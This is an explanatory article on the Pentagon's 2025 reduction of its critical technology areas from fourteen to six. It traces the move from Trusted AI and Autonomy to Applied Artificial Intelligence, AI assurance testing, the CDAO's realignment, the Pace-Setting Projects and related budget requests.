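# Emil Michael's 2025 cut of the Pentagon's critical technology areas from fourteen to six

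## What the list of critical technology areas was before 2025

In November 2025 Emil Michael, the Pentagon's research chief, cut its critical technology areas from fourteen to six. Applied Artificial Intelligence replaced Trusted AI and Autonomy on the list. According to Breaking Defense's *From lasers to logistics* (2025), Michael wanted usable technology within three years.

The list of fourteen dated from February 2022. Heidi Shyu, who held Michael's post under President Biden, drew it up. (Since September 2025 the Pentagon has also called itself the Department of War, and some official titles now use that name.)

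### The research chief and the list

The research chief, formally the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering, is a civilian who reports to the Secretary of Defense and serves as the department's chief technology officer. Official documents call the office OUSD(R&E). The post existed from 1977 to 1986, and Congress revived it in the defense authorization act for fiscal year 2017. Legislators expected the new office to take risks and to "have the latitude to fail, as appropriate", according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2024). By law, the research chief sets policy for and supervises all defense research, technology development, prototyping, experiments and developmental testing, which engineers carry out while a system is still being developed.

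A critical technology area is a field that the research chief names as a priority for the whole department. The legal basis is section 217 of the authorization act for fiscal year 2021, which requires the research chief to identify the technologies critical to the National Defense Strategy and appoint a senior official to coordinate research in each. That official writes a roadmap and keeps it current, warns of duplicated work, and advises on whether the budgets of the Army, Navy and Air Force fit the roadmap. Congress receives a progress report every year. *Defense Research and Engineering* (2026), an audit by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for Congress, is the fullest public account of how the section works in practice.

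Putting a field on the list therefore guides roadmaps, investment advice and the attention of senior officials, but it does not provide funding. The military departments draw up their own budgets, and Congress appropriates the money. The list also does not set rules for testing weapons. The research chief's authority over developmental testing comes from a different part of the law and covers all technologies, listed or not.

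The office has little control over spending. For fiscal year 2026 the Pentagon requested nearly $180 billion for research, development, test and evaluation, including more than $20 billion for science and technology. Officials told GAO that they see only top-line figures from the military departments and generally have less than two weeks to review them. In the authorization act for fiscal year 2020, Congress had removed the office's authority to supervise how the department allocates research money. GAO suggested that Congress let the research chief certify whether each department's research budget is adequate. The Army, Navy and Air Force objected that this would cause delays, add work and reduce their autonomy.

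### Principal directors and roadmaps

A principal director oversaw each area. In slides from 2022, DDRE(M), the directorate then in charge of modernization, described principal directors as "meant to work quickly". They were to set the department's technical direction in their field, develop roadmaps and make sure technologies reached operational use. Later, an Assistant Secretary for Critical Technologies managed most of the areas, including AI, while a separate science and technology office managed advanced materials, biotechnology, wireless technology and quantum science.

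Each roadmap contained near-, mid- and far-term objectives for one area. OUSD(R&E)'s *Critical Technologies (ASD(CT))* says that roadmaps "set the technical direction for the DoD" and align companies, universities and foreign partners behind it. The Pentagon used them to tell the military departments where to invest and to check whether proposed budgets supported those priorities.

The roadmaps varied greatly in quality. GAO read all fourteen and found detail on the workforce in three, on laboratories and other infrastructure in eight, and on the industrial base in five. The quantum roadmap described possible applications at length, while the one on human-machine interfaces offered little more than a basic introduction. Officials attributed the differences partly to a lack of formal guidance, which left each principal director to decide whom to consult and when the document was complete.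 One official estimated that the office's data collection caught only 70 to 80 percent of the technology projects under way in the military departments. Some principal directors filled the gaps by asking people they knew.

A principal director who found a mismatch between roadmap and budget could do little to correct it. For example, members of Congress wanted the Pentagon to consolidate the military departments' separate efforts on alternatives to GPS, but the research chief's office could not order this and had to rely on persuasion. *Pentagon Research Chief Tightens List of Top Technology Priorities*, an article in Air & Space Forces Magazine, quotes a former official who described the same problem in the first Trump administration. Most principal directors then "were in charge of roadmaps, but not money", the official said, and some of the people who did control budgets "refused to execute"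 the roadmaps. This is one anonymous recollection, but GAO's later findings are consistent with it.

In fiscal year 2025, the military departments invested across the listed technology areas, at very different levels. The list may not have prompted all of this spending, since the Air Force would presumably have funded hypersonics research without it.

### From ten priorities to fourteen areas

The list grew out of the "modernization priorities" of the 2018 National Defense Strategy. Michael Griffin, then the Pentagon's research chief, gave Congress ten of them in *Statement of Michael D Griffin* (2019): hypersonics, directed energy, space, autonomy, cyber, quantum science, microelectronics, biotechnology, artificial intelligence with machine learning, and networked command, control and communications. Each priority had an assistant director who acted as a "portfolio manager" for the whole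 department. The one for AI reported directly to Griffin and his deputy because of the field's importance and breadth.

The addition of 5G wireless soon brought the list to eleven areas. Possehl (2020) included it in a list of priorities presented for the research chief's office, and the Congressional Research Service (2021) gave the same eleven in December 2021, shortly before Shyu's memo. Shyu therefore expanded the list from eleven to fourteen, as Air & Space Forces Magazine says.

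GAO counts eleven of Shyu's fourteen areas as earlier priorities, but a comparison of the names gives ten, because Shyu combined AI and autonomy, which Griffin had listed separately. The four new areas were advanced materials, renewable energy, advanced computing and software, and human-machine interfaces. Some older priorities were also given broader names. For example, 5G became "FutureG" to cover later generations of wireless technology.

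Shyu set out the new list on 1 February 2022 in a six-page memo, OUSD(R&E)'s *USD(R&E) Technology Vision for an Era of Competition* (2022). It sorts the areas into three groups, according to the approach that each kind of technology needs:

- **Seed areas of emerging opportunity**, where the technology is at an early stage: biotechnology; quantum science; future generation wireless technology (FutureG); advanced materials.
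- **Effective adoption areas**, where there is already "vibrant commercial sector activity": trusted AI and autonomy; space technology; human-machine interfaces; microelectronics; advanced computing and software; renewable energy generation and storage; integrated network systems-of-systems.
- **Defense-specific areas**, where the Pentagon has to lead development itself: directed energy; hypersonics; integrated sensing and cyber.

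Shyu wrote that the department would update its priorities as its strategy and the technologies changed. The fourteen areas reappeared in the Department of Defense's *National Defense Science & Technology Strategy 2023* and stayed in force until Michael cut them to six in 2025.

### The entry on Trusted AI and Autonomy

The memo's one-paragraph entry on AI mostly defines terms. Shyu describes AI as the branch of software engineering that extends software to tasks that now require human intelligence. Machine learning is the part of AI that trains models on example data, simulations or real-world experience instead of programming them directly. Autonomy is the discipline of expanding what robots can do while limiting the need for human interaction. Shyu calls trusted AI and trusted autonomous systems "imperative to dominate future conflicts". The entry ends with a commitment that, as these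 technologies mature, the department will focus on "evidence-based AI-assurance and enabling operational effectiveness".

The old area covered both parts of that last phrase: evidence that a system works, and getting military value out of it. Shyu's placement of AI among the effective adoption areas also suggests this. Elsewhere in the memo, Shyu urged the department to "quickly adopt the best commercial dual-use technologies", meaning products with both civilian and military uses.

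Shyu emphasized speed before Michael did, promising rapid prototyping, continuous joint experiments and "alternative pathways to rapidly field technologies". She also promised to support reform of how the Pentagon allocates resources. Breaking Defense's *Pentagon developing ‘National Defense Science and Technology’ strategy* noted at the time that the memo contained no specific reforms or timetable. Margarita Konaev, a researcher at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, told FedScoop that the list showed the Pentagon wanted to move toward a battlefield where AI-enabled machines work alongside troops.

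The memo does not define "trusted" or "assurance". A shorter entry on OUSD(R&E)'s website keeps the line about dominating future conflicts but omits the sentence on assurance. The work that followed is a better guide to what the words meant in practice.

### What AI assurance means

AI assurance means testing and analyzing an AI system to produce evidence that it does what it should under the conditions in which people will use it.

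Developers might, for example, train an image classifier to find trucks in drone footage, using film from clear summer days. In new footage of the same kind, it might find 95 of every 100 trucks (the figures here are invented). That result is of little use to a unit in a snowbound valley, because snow changes outlines, contrast and shadows, and the training film contained none. Testers therefore gather footage in snow, in fog and at dusk, and count the misses and false alarms in each. If the classifier finds only 60 of every 100 trucks in snow, the evidence supports a narrower claim, that the system is dependable in clear daylight but unreliable in snow. The developers can then retrain and retest it, or the commander can restrict its use.

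Kimberly Sablon, the principal director for Trusted AI and Autonomy, made the same point about terrain in OUSD(R&E)'s *The Importance of AI* (2024). Sablon said military systems have to perform across different missions and surroundings, "whether in a jungle environment vice to an urban environment". Assurance for these systems also has to include tests against opponents who try to fool them, for example by disguising a truck so that the classifier overlooks it or by tampering with the model's training data.

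Another part is what specialists call "calibrated trust", which means that a user relies on a system as much as its reliability warrants. An operator who knows about the snow problem will check the classifier's output in winter and rely on it in summer. One who doesn't know about it may trust the classifier too much, or stop using it after one bad day.

### What the area did in practice

Sablon oversaw AI and autonomy research across the Pentagon and, according to the conference biography in NDIA's *Dr. Kim Sablon*, shaped its direction "with an emphasis on trust and responsible decision making". The clearest product of that emphasis was the Center for Calibrated Trust Measurement and Evaluation (CaTE), a test centre that the research chief's office and Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute launched in 2023.

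At the time, there were no established standards for testing and measuring calibrated trust in AI systems, according to Carnegie Mellon University's *SEI and DOD Center To Ensure Trustworthiness in AI Systems*. CaTE was to develop standards and methods for "providing evidence for assurance", so that the Pentagon could establish that systems were safe and reliable before putting them into users' hands. It would try out AI systems in live, virtual and mixed exercises with a person involved in the decisions. The user, Sablon said, "has to understand the capabilities and limitations of the AI system". An Army laboratory took on the weapons work, which *Trust in AI and Autonomous Systems*, by Mezzacappa, Cheng and colleagues, describes as developing standards for measuring calibrated trust in AI-enabled armament systems.

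Sablon's published plans went well beyond testing. Sablon's slides, *Secure, Robust and Scalable AI/Autonomy*, set out three focus areas: robust AI, scaling AI, and human-centered AI and autonomy. The slides are undated but carry the name of an office that the Pentagon replaced in July 2023. They describe five pilot "AI hubs", which worked on areas such as sonar, signals intelligence and maneuver, and which Sablon hoped to extend to radar and other kinds of data. Sablon also planned an academic centre for testing autonomous systems, and promised to support and expand all of this work "as funding allows".

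A later set of slides from the same office, OUSD(R&E)'s *Cognitive Autonomy*, includes a one-page version of the area's roadmap. Its four lines of work were:

- resilient networks of autonomous systems;
- sensing that holds up against attempts to deceive it;
- AI that runs across many scattered machines instead of one central computer;
- trust and coordination between people and machines.

The second and fourth lines deal with assurance, while the first and third are mostly about new capability. According to the slides, AI systems "can be brittle and prone to breaking" and need continuous adversarial testing, in which testers act as the enemy, from development through deployment. OUSD(R&E) also used the slides to promote AI Passport, a software framework through which Pentagon laboratories, companies and allies could share datasets, models and test results. It presented AI Passport as a way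 to develop and apply AI faster, so the project was meant to improve speed as well as trust.

The office also counted what reached users. Maynard Holliday, then performing the duties of Assistant Secretary for Critical Technologies, reported more than 83 successful "transitions" for Trusted AI and Autonomy in *CTO Panel* (2024). That was the highest of the seven areas' counts in the briefing, ahead of 59 for integrated sensing and cyber and 9 for directed energy. The examples included wind-powered drones for watching the sea, software that detects falsified media, and automated target recognition for finding mines.

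The total should be read with care because the Pentagon uses the term "transition" loosely. Under an August 2022 definition that GAO cites, it can mean fielding a new capability or handing a technology to industry or another agency. About 60 percent of the transitions that Holliday's office tracked across its areas had already reached military commands and other Pentagon organizations, while the other 40 percent were in acquisition programs for later delivery. Other organizations, such as the Air Force Research Laboratory and the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency, had developed the AI systems that Holliday named. Holliday gave no test results for any of these systems.

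## How and why fourteen areas became six

In late August 2025, three months after taking office, Michael told a conference of the National Defense Industrial Association, a trade group, that the list had become too long. He said it was a "tradition" for each new research chief to add a few areas, so there would eventually be an "endless number" of them, according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon to trim list of critical technology areas*. The tradition was only a few years old, but Shyu had kept every field she inherited.

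Michael told reporters that AI, directed energy and hypersonics would stay, and promised more news in about a month, according to Breaking Defense's *DoD R&E chief says Pentagon will trim ‘critical technology’ list* (2025). The news did not come until 13 November, when he sent a memo to senior Pentagon officials and to the combatant commands, the headquarters that run US military operations. University of Arizona's *War Department refocuses on AI, hypersonics and directed energy* (2025) quotes his main reason, that the fourteen areas "did not provide the focus that the threat environment of today requires". Four days later he announced the new list in a video on social media. "Fourteen priorities in truth means no priorities at all," he said, according to Breaking Defense.

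### The six areas

The fullest official description comes from Michael (2026), in *Statement by the Honorable Emil Michael*, written testimony for a House subcommittee. The six areas are:

- Applied Artificial Intelligence: AI for combat, intelligence analysis and office work.
- Biomanufacturing: using microbes and other living systems to make materials that the military now buys through vulnerable supply chains.
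- Contested Logistics Technologies: keeping forces supplied while an enemy attacks their supply lines, for example with autonomous delivery vehicles or by making spare parts on the spot.
- Quantum and Battlefield Information Dominance (Q-BID): communications, sensing and navigation that still work when an enemy jams radio or GPS.
- Scaled Directed Energy: lasers and microwave weapons that can shoot down drones and missiles at a low cost per shot.
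- Scaled Hypersonics: large numbers of affordable missiles that fly at more than five times the speed of sound, along with defenses against such missiles.

"Scaled" refers to mass production. The Pentagon has had prototypes of both kinds of weapon for years, and Michael wants them in quantity.

### The case for a shorter list

Michael mainly argued that the Pentagon should focus its attention on fewer technologies. In August 2025 he described a "pyramid hierarchy", with a few technologies at the top that people should "wake up every day thinking about". Other fields would still get effort and money. His criticism of the old list was stronger by May 2026, when he wrote in his testimony that it had "diluted our resources, confused industry" and slowed progress. He gave no example there of a project that the long list had delayed or left short of money.

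The weaknesses GAO found under the old list support part of this complaint, but a shorter list does not by itself give the office better roadmaps or more control over budgets.

Michael's other argument was that roadmaps should become sprints. DefenseScoop quotes him defining a sprint by what the office could achieve "in the next two to three years". The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds high-risk research, would handle long-term innovation, and universities "will always have the basic research". Michael's own office would work on technology that was nearly ready but did not yet have an established acquisition program.

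This division of labor depends on steady funding for the longer-term work. At a Senate Armed Services Committee hearing on 19 May 2026 (*To Receive Testimony on the Science and Technology Priorities*, 2026), the Army's research official, Chris Manning, said that the Army had reduced its basic research program in the 2027 budget request and asked for more applied research, but that it remained committed to fundamental science. A Pentagon that shortens the horizon of its research chief's office and also trims basic research is relying heavily on DARPA.

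### The three selection criteria

Trevor Tiedeman, who directs strategic communications for Michael's office, told Breaking Defense that Michael had judged the fourteen areas by three criteria.

The first criterion was "alignment with Secretary Hegseth's priorities". It ties the list to the current Secretary of Defense, Pete Hegseth, so a new secretary could have reason to change it.

The second was whether an area suited sprints with set milestones. This favors technologies close to production. Directed energy fits well. Michael told senators that the science was "largely done" and that engineers now had to make the weapons cheaper and smaller. Quantum technology fits less well, so Michael gave priority to quantum sensors and advanced atomic clocks, which offer "the most immediate operational value", while research on quantum computing continues.

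The third criterion was whether an area needed the under secretary to coordinate work across the department. Breaking Defense noted that Hegseth's team had been pushing authority down to the military services. Under this criterion, an important technology can leave the list if one service can manage it alone. Space may have been dropped for this reason, since the Pentagon has a separate Space Force, but Tiedeman did not explain the decision on any single area.

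None of the criteria concerns long-run scientific value, technical risk or how far the United States leads or trails China. A field that might transform warfare in fifteen years would still do badly on the second criterion. Michael says the choice followed a "rigorous, data-driven and threat-informed analysis" and consultation with the military services, intelligence agencies and industry. He does not describe the data in the testimony or explain how he weighed the criteria against one another.

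### What happened to the fourteen areas

Seven of the old areas have a visible successor on the new list, and the other seven have none by name. Tiedeman confirmed only one merger, which put FutureG, integrated sensing and cyber, and quantum science into Q-BID. Breaking Defense's article and DefenseScoop's *Pentagon pares down list of critical emerging technology areas* suggested where other work might go, and a former official made further suggestions to Air & Space Forces Magazine.

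| Area on the 2022 list | Successor on the 2025 list | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Biotechnology | Biomanufacturing | Same field, narrowed to production |
| Quantum science | Q-BID | Confirmed by Tiedeman |
| Future generation wireless (FutureG) | Q-BID | Confirmed by Tiedeman |
| Integrated sensing and cyber | Q-BID | Confirmed by Tiedeman |
| Trusted AI and autonomy | Applied Artificial Intelligence | Same field under a new name |
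| Directed energy | Scaled Directed Energy | Name carried over |
| Hypersonics | Scaled Hypersonics | Name carried over |
| Advanced materials | None by name | Guess: several areas (Breaking Defense) |
| Microelectronics | None by name | Guesses: several areas (Breaking Defense); Applied AI (former official) |
| Space technology | None by name | Guess: Q-BID (Breaking Defense, DefenseScoop) |
| Integrated network systems-of-systems | None by name | Guesses: Q-BID (Breaking Defense, DefenseScoop); Applied AI (former official) |
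| Advanced computing and software | None by name | Guess: Applied AI (Breaking Defense, DefenseScoop) |
| Human-machine interfaces | None by name | Guess: Applied AI (Breaking Defense, DefenseScoop) |
| Renewable energy generation and storage | None by name | Guess: Contested Logistics or Biomanufacturing (Breaking Defense) |

Counts of the demoted areas differ. Air & Space Forces Magazine lists nine because it includes FutureG and integrated sensing and cyber. Those two areas lost their own headings but, according to Tiedeman, remain in the portfolio.

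Contested logistics is the only new heading. It names a military problem, so officials can include any technology that helps solve it. Much of the work is older than the heading. DefenseScoop reported that all six areas contain capabilities from the previous administration's priorities.

The cut is therefore smaller than it looks. The six new areas include at least seven of the old ones and, if the reporters guessed correctly, some work from all fourteen. Q-BID alone covers atomic clocks, radio, electronic warfare and post-quantum cryptography, which protects data against future quantum computers. A former official told Air & Space Forces Magazine that the new list could be seen as "grouping some of the previous priorities under a single title". Whether this focuses the Pentagon's work depends on what the managers of each area stop doing, and the Pentagon has not published a list of cancelled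 projects.

### Sprints and senior officials

Each area consists of sprints that last 12 to 36 months and should end in a usable capability. Michael describes the sprint as a private-sector method. In the November memo, he warned that the sprints would require "unprecedented coordination" between his office, the military departments and the combatant commands.

On 29 January 2026 Michael's office named one accountable senior official for each area, in the Office of the Under Secretary of War for Research and Engineering's *Senior Officials Announced for the War Department’s Six CTAs* (2026):

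- Applied Artificial Intelligence: Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Officer.
- Biomanufacturing: Gary Vora, formerly the Navy's principal scientist for biotechnology.
- Contested Logistics Technologies: Robert Mantz, who had overseen energy storage and power programs during more than four decades of federal service.
- Q-BID: Kevin Rudd, a specialist in radar and electronic warfare who had worked at DARPA and the Office of Naval Research.
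- Scaled Directed Energy: Christopher Vergien, who oversees the high-energy laser and high-power microwave systems.
- Scaled Hypersonics: James Weber, who had more than 33 years of experience with hypersonic systems.

The law already required a senior official and a roadmap for each critical technology, so the deadlines are the main change. Michael also kept the old principal directors. Tiedeman told Breaking Defense that none of them would have to leave the research chief's office, and that the office would keep investing in technologies outside the six areas.

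It is less clear whether the new leaders control more money than their predecessors did. A former official told Air & Space Forces Magazine in November 2025 of "an effort now to give each principal director some budget authority", but the magazine reported that Michael had not announced any such change. Without that authority, a senior official who finds a service underfunding a sprint has the same problem as the old principal directors.

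The public cannot easily check progress on the six areas. *Critical Technologies (ASW(CT))*, a web page about them from the Office of the Under Secretary of War for Research and Engineering, directs readers to roadmaps, plans and reports that only people with a Pentagon identity card can open.

### Reactions to the shorter list

Few people objected to shortening the list. A former Pentagon technology official told Air & Space Forces Magazine that the new one was "a good list". The former official thought some of the old entries, such as 5G, were pet interests of earlier leaders, and most of the others were "enablers" too broad to need constant attention from senior leaders. Microelectronics is an enabler in this sense because almost every modern weapon needs chips. That is also a reason to worry about dropping it, since a chip shortage would slow work in all six areas.

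The opening remarks at a House hearing on 14 May 2026 were mild. Don Bacon, the Republican who chaired it, described the reorganization of Michael's office as an effort to concentrate investment and give industry clear signals. He and Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat, both asked how it was working, according to Rev's transcript, *Military Innovation Hearing*. Senators pressed harder on individual areas five days later. Joni Ernst, a Republican, asked what Michael would do to sustain biomanufacturing, and Gary Peters, a Democrat, asked how the Pentagon would accelerate directed energy within 36 months.

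Leggieri argued in *Unleashing Tech Dominance in DOD*, an analysis for the consultancy Federal Budget IQ, that cutting the list to six areas makes it easier for companies to see where the Pentagon will probably concentrate its money in fiscal year 2027. Cushman observed in *Special Report*, an article for the defense publisher Janes, that the new areas center on battlefield uses, whereas many of the old ones were dual-use or further from combat. The new list could therefore be less informative for companies whose products serve both military and civilian customers.

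James Giordano of the National Defense University welcomed the six areas but thought their main value would come from combining them. *Convergent Critical Technologies Part 1* (Giordano, 2025) gives the example of quantum sensors that detect an enemy preparing its forces, AI that picks out targets from the data, and hypersonic missiles that strike them. Separate leaders with separate deadlines would need to work closely together to build such a system.

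The American Institute of Physics covered the change without taking a side. In its article *Department of Defense Narrows R&D Priorities List*, McKenzie (2025) reported that the new list "ditches" renewable energy and microelectronics. She added that the White House keeps a separate list of critical and emerging technologies, which overlaps with the Pentagon's.

Michael has responded several times to the worry about dropped fields. At the Senate hearing he said that "space and microelectronics remain important" and that his office would make sure they continued to receive attention and resources. He told the House subcommittee that the six areas would "benefit most from attention, advocacy, and resources at my level". These statements are compatible, but Michael promised the dropped fields only an unspecified amount of money. Space also has support elsewhere in the government. The White House's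 *National Security Science and Technology Strategy*, published in August 2026, names undersea, space and AI as battlefield priorities, according to *OSTP Issues National Security Science, Tech Strategy* (Smith, 2026).

### Whether money followed the list

In written testimony, Michael claimed that the six areas "mandate how the Department allocates its investments, talent and leadership". The budget requests for fiscal year 2027, which officials described at the Senate Armed Services Committee hearing, are less closely tied to the six areas than he claimed.

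Michael said his office had asked for about $1 billion more for core research, development, test and evaluation than the year before. The increase would pay for hypersonics and some of the other critical areas, but he did not say how much each would get.

The Air Force raised its science and technology request by about 10 percent, from $2.534 billion to $2.78 billion. Janet Wolfson, its witness, told senators that the request increased investment in critical technology areas. When Jack Reed, the committee's senior Democrat, asked for details, Wolfson named four fields on or close to the list. She said that hypersonics had received significant increases, directed energy had stayed level, and the Air Force had taken "some near-term risk in biomanufacturing and autonomous AI for collaborative platforms", which in budget language usually means giving them less money than planners would like.

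The Army asked for about 11 percent more, with the largest increases in long-range weapons, defenses against drones, and disrupting enemy command and targeting systems. It accepted risk in autonomy and in command, control and communications, where it expected commercial companies to invest. The Navy's request fell from $2.55 billion to $2.408 billion, partly because the Navy moved money from technology development to prototyping. That move fits Michael's emphasis on delivery, although Dave Tremper, the Navy's witness, did not attribute it to the list.

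The Pentagon also sought a much larger increase that had little to do with the six headings. Ernst said that it wanted to raise funding for the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, which coordinates work on drones and other autonomous systems, from $225 million to about $55 billion. Michael described this request and another for computing power as separate from the $1 billion increase for his core research budget. Autonomy had disappeared from the names on the list six months earlier.

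All of these are requests, and Congress often changes them. For 2026 the Army requested $2.48 billion for science and technology and received more than $4 billion.

Biomanufacturing is the clearest case where naming an area a priority did not protect existing work in it. Ernst cited a GAO finding that the Pentagon planned to wind down two of its three major biomanufacturing initiatives by fiscal years 2027 and 2028. Michael said he did not know why officials had made those decisions and would have to get back to Ernst. He pointed instead to a new Biotechnology Management Office, which Congress had required, and to his team's support for it.

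Quantum technology has attracted more money, but much of it goes through DARPA. Leggieri found $358.1 million for quantum work in one DARPA budget line for fiscal year 2026, compared with $59.5 million in the Pentagon's line for quantum applications. In October 2026 the Pentagon announced about $350 million in quantum computing initiatives, according to a summary by Newsroom America. That total included DARPA's program to test whether companies can build useful quantum computers and a conditional commitment to lend PsiQuantum $150 million. Michael had ranked quantum computing below sensors and clocks for immediate military use.

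### Results by late 2026

No public tally exists of sprints started, finished or missed. Michael gave the House subcommittee one example of a sprint, GenAI.mil, a set of commercial AI tools for Pentagon staff. The platform had been running for five months by mid-May 2026, so it opened within weeks of the November announcement. Its developers must have done much of the work before the new list existed.

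Evidence from the weapons areas is also hard to connect to the sprints. In the testimony, Michael reported two flights of a recoverable hypersonic test vehicle 24 days apart, but he gave no dates and credited the Test Resource Management Center, the Pentagon office that oversees test ranges. For directed energy, he told Peters that a major demonstration would take place in summer 2028 as part of Golden Dome, the planned missile defense system for the United States. That would be within 36 months of the announcement, but much of the engineering money comes from Golden Dome, so the weapons might have advanced on a similar schedule without being on the list.

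It is too early to judge most of the sprints. Even a 12-month sprint that began when the senior officials took up their roles in January 2026 would run until January 2027, and the longest could continue into 2029.

The list was still in use in the autumn of 2026. On 2 October the Pentagon announced a partnership with the CIA and In-Q-Tel, an investment firm that finds commercial technology for the intelligence agencies. The partners would look for products across "six critical areas" and try to bring prototypes to battlefield evaluation within 12 months, according to Newsroom America. The position of the six leaders is less certain. The Office of the Under Secretary of War for Research and Engineering's *Critical Technology Areas* still listed all six in March 2026, and Stanley testified beside Michael in May, but the October summary does not mention them.

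## What Applied Artificial Intelligence consists of

Applied Artificial Intelligence covers the use of AI anywhere in the Pentagon, from drafting letters to picking out targets. In the November 2025 memo, which the University of Arizona quotes, Michael wrote that the department "must become an 'AI-First' organization". Two months later, in the Department of War's *Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2026), Hegseth explained that this means asking how staff would have designed each procedure if they had had today's AI, then rebuilding it that way.

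### The official wording

The public descriptions of the area are very short. The Office of the Under Secretary of War for Research and Engineering devotes two sentences to AI in its one-page summary of the six areas. It calls AI the "cornerstone" of a strategy to achieve "decision superiority", which roughly means that commanders understand a situation and act on it faster than the enemy. It also promises to embed AI in command-and-control systems, which commanders use to follow events and give orders. The office's website has one sentence on the area, about revolutionizing "decision-making and operational efficiency" in line with the White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025.

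In the 2022 memo, Shyu treated AI as a field of engineering and promised assurance as well as operational effectiveness. Michael's version is about an organization and how widely it uses AI. The name no longer includes "trusted" or "autonomy", and neither of the short descriptions mentions assurance or testing.

These few lines do not prove that the Pentagon gave up assurance work. The website entry on the old area also left out assurance, yet Sablon's team worked on it. The detailed roadmaps, where a plan for testing would normally appear, are not public. Lopez (2025), in *War Department narrows technology development focus to half dozen areas*, an article for the Pentagon's own news service, also noted that under the AI Action Plan the department is to make its use of AI "secure and reliable". The new name shows what Michael wanted to emphasize, but it is not evidence of what happened to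 the testers.

### Where autonomy went

Autonomy is no longer a named area, but it is still part of the work. In the January 2026 strategy, Hegseth listed "autonomy, C-C5ISRT, and advanced manufacturing" among the efforts under the six areas, though none of the three is the name of an area. (C-C5ISRT means disrupting an enemy's command, surveillance and targeting systems.)

Some autonomy work now falls under other headings. Michael put autonomous delivery vehicles under contested logistics in his May 2026 testimony, and one of the Pentagon's new AI projects develops drone swarms. The largest sums are outside the list, in the request for the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group. Autonomy no longer has its own senior official and roadmap, so the list no longer shows who coordinates research on self-driving vehicles, drones and robot boats across the services.

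### The office in charge

Cameron Stanley leads the area because he runs the Chief Digital and AI Office (CDAO), which supplies the Pentagon with data and AI tools. Deputy Secretary Steve Feinberg put the office under Michael on 14 August 2025, three months before the new list came out. Until then, its head had reported directly to the deputy secretary.

The Congressional Research Service called the move "an effective demotion" in *Realignment of DOD’s Chief Digital and AI Officer (CDAO)* (2025). It quotes Jack Shanahan, a retired general who was the first director of the office's predecessor, the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center. Shanahan thought the military would take the change to mean "This isn't a priority." Feinberg said the move was meant to put AI strategy, development and use under one official and to deliver tools faster. Andrew Mapes, the office's acting second-in-command,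 said in Federal News Network's *AI & Data Exchange 2026* (2026) that the move had made the office "much more focused on execution of capability".

Mapes was defending his own organization, but events have mostly supported him. AI has remained a priority, although the office no longer reports directly to the deputy secretary. Michael told reporters in December 2025 that wide deployment of AI was his top priority, according to Nextgov/FCW's *More AI tools coming in days or weeks, Pentagon R&D chief says*. A month later Hegseth gave the office authority to order the release of data held elsewhere in the department, and required anyone who refused a request to justify the refusal to Michael within seven days.

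*An early look at the Pentagon's plan to deliver AI at scale* (Vincent, 2025) reported that it also lost many senior leaders and technical staff during the Trump administration's cuts to the federal workforce. Michael said he had to "rebuild talent" and was setting aside time every Tuesday for recruiting.

Stanley has contracts, software platforms and more than a million users, whereas Sablon depended on the military services to act on her advice. He once ran Project Maven, the Pentagon's best-known AI program, and later worked for Amazon Web Services. He can give people tools without first persuading the Army or Navy to pay for them. It is less clear who will push for AI research that is still years from a product.

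The office's structure has shifted in the same direction. Its February 2025 organization chart shows a deputy for "Acquisition & Assurance" (CDAO, 2025). CDAO's 2026 website lists deputies for warfighting, intelligence, enterprise (office work) and policy. Assurance no longer appears in a deputy's title, though the assurance staff may well have continued under another name.

### Adapting commercial models

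Michael wants the Pentagon to adapt commercial AI models instead of building its own. He told reporters in December 2025 that consumers had little access to AI when the Pentagon set up its Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO). He said four companies, Anthropic, xAI, OpenAI and Google, were now investing hundreds of billions of dollars, and the office could concentrate on fitting their products to military uses. CDAO (2025) had already described this goal in August, when it announced its move to Michael's organization and said the Pentagon should be an enterprise that "rapidly adopts cutting-edge commercial AI technologies".

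GAMECHANGER, the Pentagon's own AI-supported search engine for more than 50,000 defense policy documents, illustrates the approach. In June 2026 the CDAO retired the application and began moving its contents into GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's platform for commercial AI, starting with Google's Gemini (CDAO, 2026).

In *Science and Technology Posture Hearing*, Stanley (2026) told Congress that the Pentagon must "leverage – not compete with" industry. He said his office could now award some contracts in as little as 45 days, down from years. But the same statement includes plans for the Pentagon to make AI models as well as buy them. It would train "the largest, most complex foundational AI models" with classified data at national computing centers of more than 100 megawatts.

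### The seven Pace-Setting Projects

Michael divides the military's uses of AI into office work, intelligence and warfighting. Hegseth's January 2026 strategy has the same three categories, with seven Pace-Setting Projects spread across them.

| Project | Use | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Swarm Forge | Warfighting | Elite units and technology companies try out ways of fighting with and against AI, including drone swarms |
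| Agent Network | Warfighting | AI agents, which carry out tasks of several steps, help to plan campaigns and manage battles |
| Ender's Foundry | Warfighting | Simulations in which forces can develop tactics against opponents who use AI |
| Open Arsenal | Intelligence | Faster development of weapons from technical intelligence, "in hours not years" |
| Project Grant | Intelligence | Deterrence through "dynamic pressure" instead of fixed positions |
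| GenAI.mil | Office work | Commercial AI models for all three million military and civilian personnel |
| Enterprise Agents | Office work | A standard method for building and deploying AI agents in offices |

Each project has one leader and a partner organization. The leaders demonstrate their progress every month to the deputy secretary and Michael. Hegseth wanted future users to give a first demonstration of each project by early July 2026. He also told every military department, combatant command and defense agency to choose at least three projects of its own to follow the seven. CDAO ranks this larger group by "speed and impact".

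The reports are supposed to cover how quickly teams deploy and update their systems, how many people use them and what difference they make to missions. Hegseth wrote that future resources would depend mainly on the figures for use and mission impact, which gives project leaders a strong reason to attract users. Because users are much easier to count than effects on a mission, user numbers could easily dominate the reports.

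Stanley told the House subcommittee in May that all seven projects had started. Indo-Pacific Command co-leads two of them, Agent Network and Project Grant, and DARPA is a partner in Ender's Foundry. Stanley gave numbers only for GenAI.mil.

These arrangements come from Hegseth's strategy, not from the list of critical technology areas. In his testimony, Michael connected the two by calling the strategy the "detailed roadmap" for putting AI to use. In practice the same people run both, but Hegseth could have ordered all seven projects under the old list.

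### The 30-day target

Hegseth told CDAO to arrange with suppliers for the Pentagon to deploy the latest models within 30 days of their public release. He made this "a primary procurement criterion", so a company that cannot meet that deadline should find it harder to win contracts.

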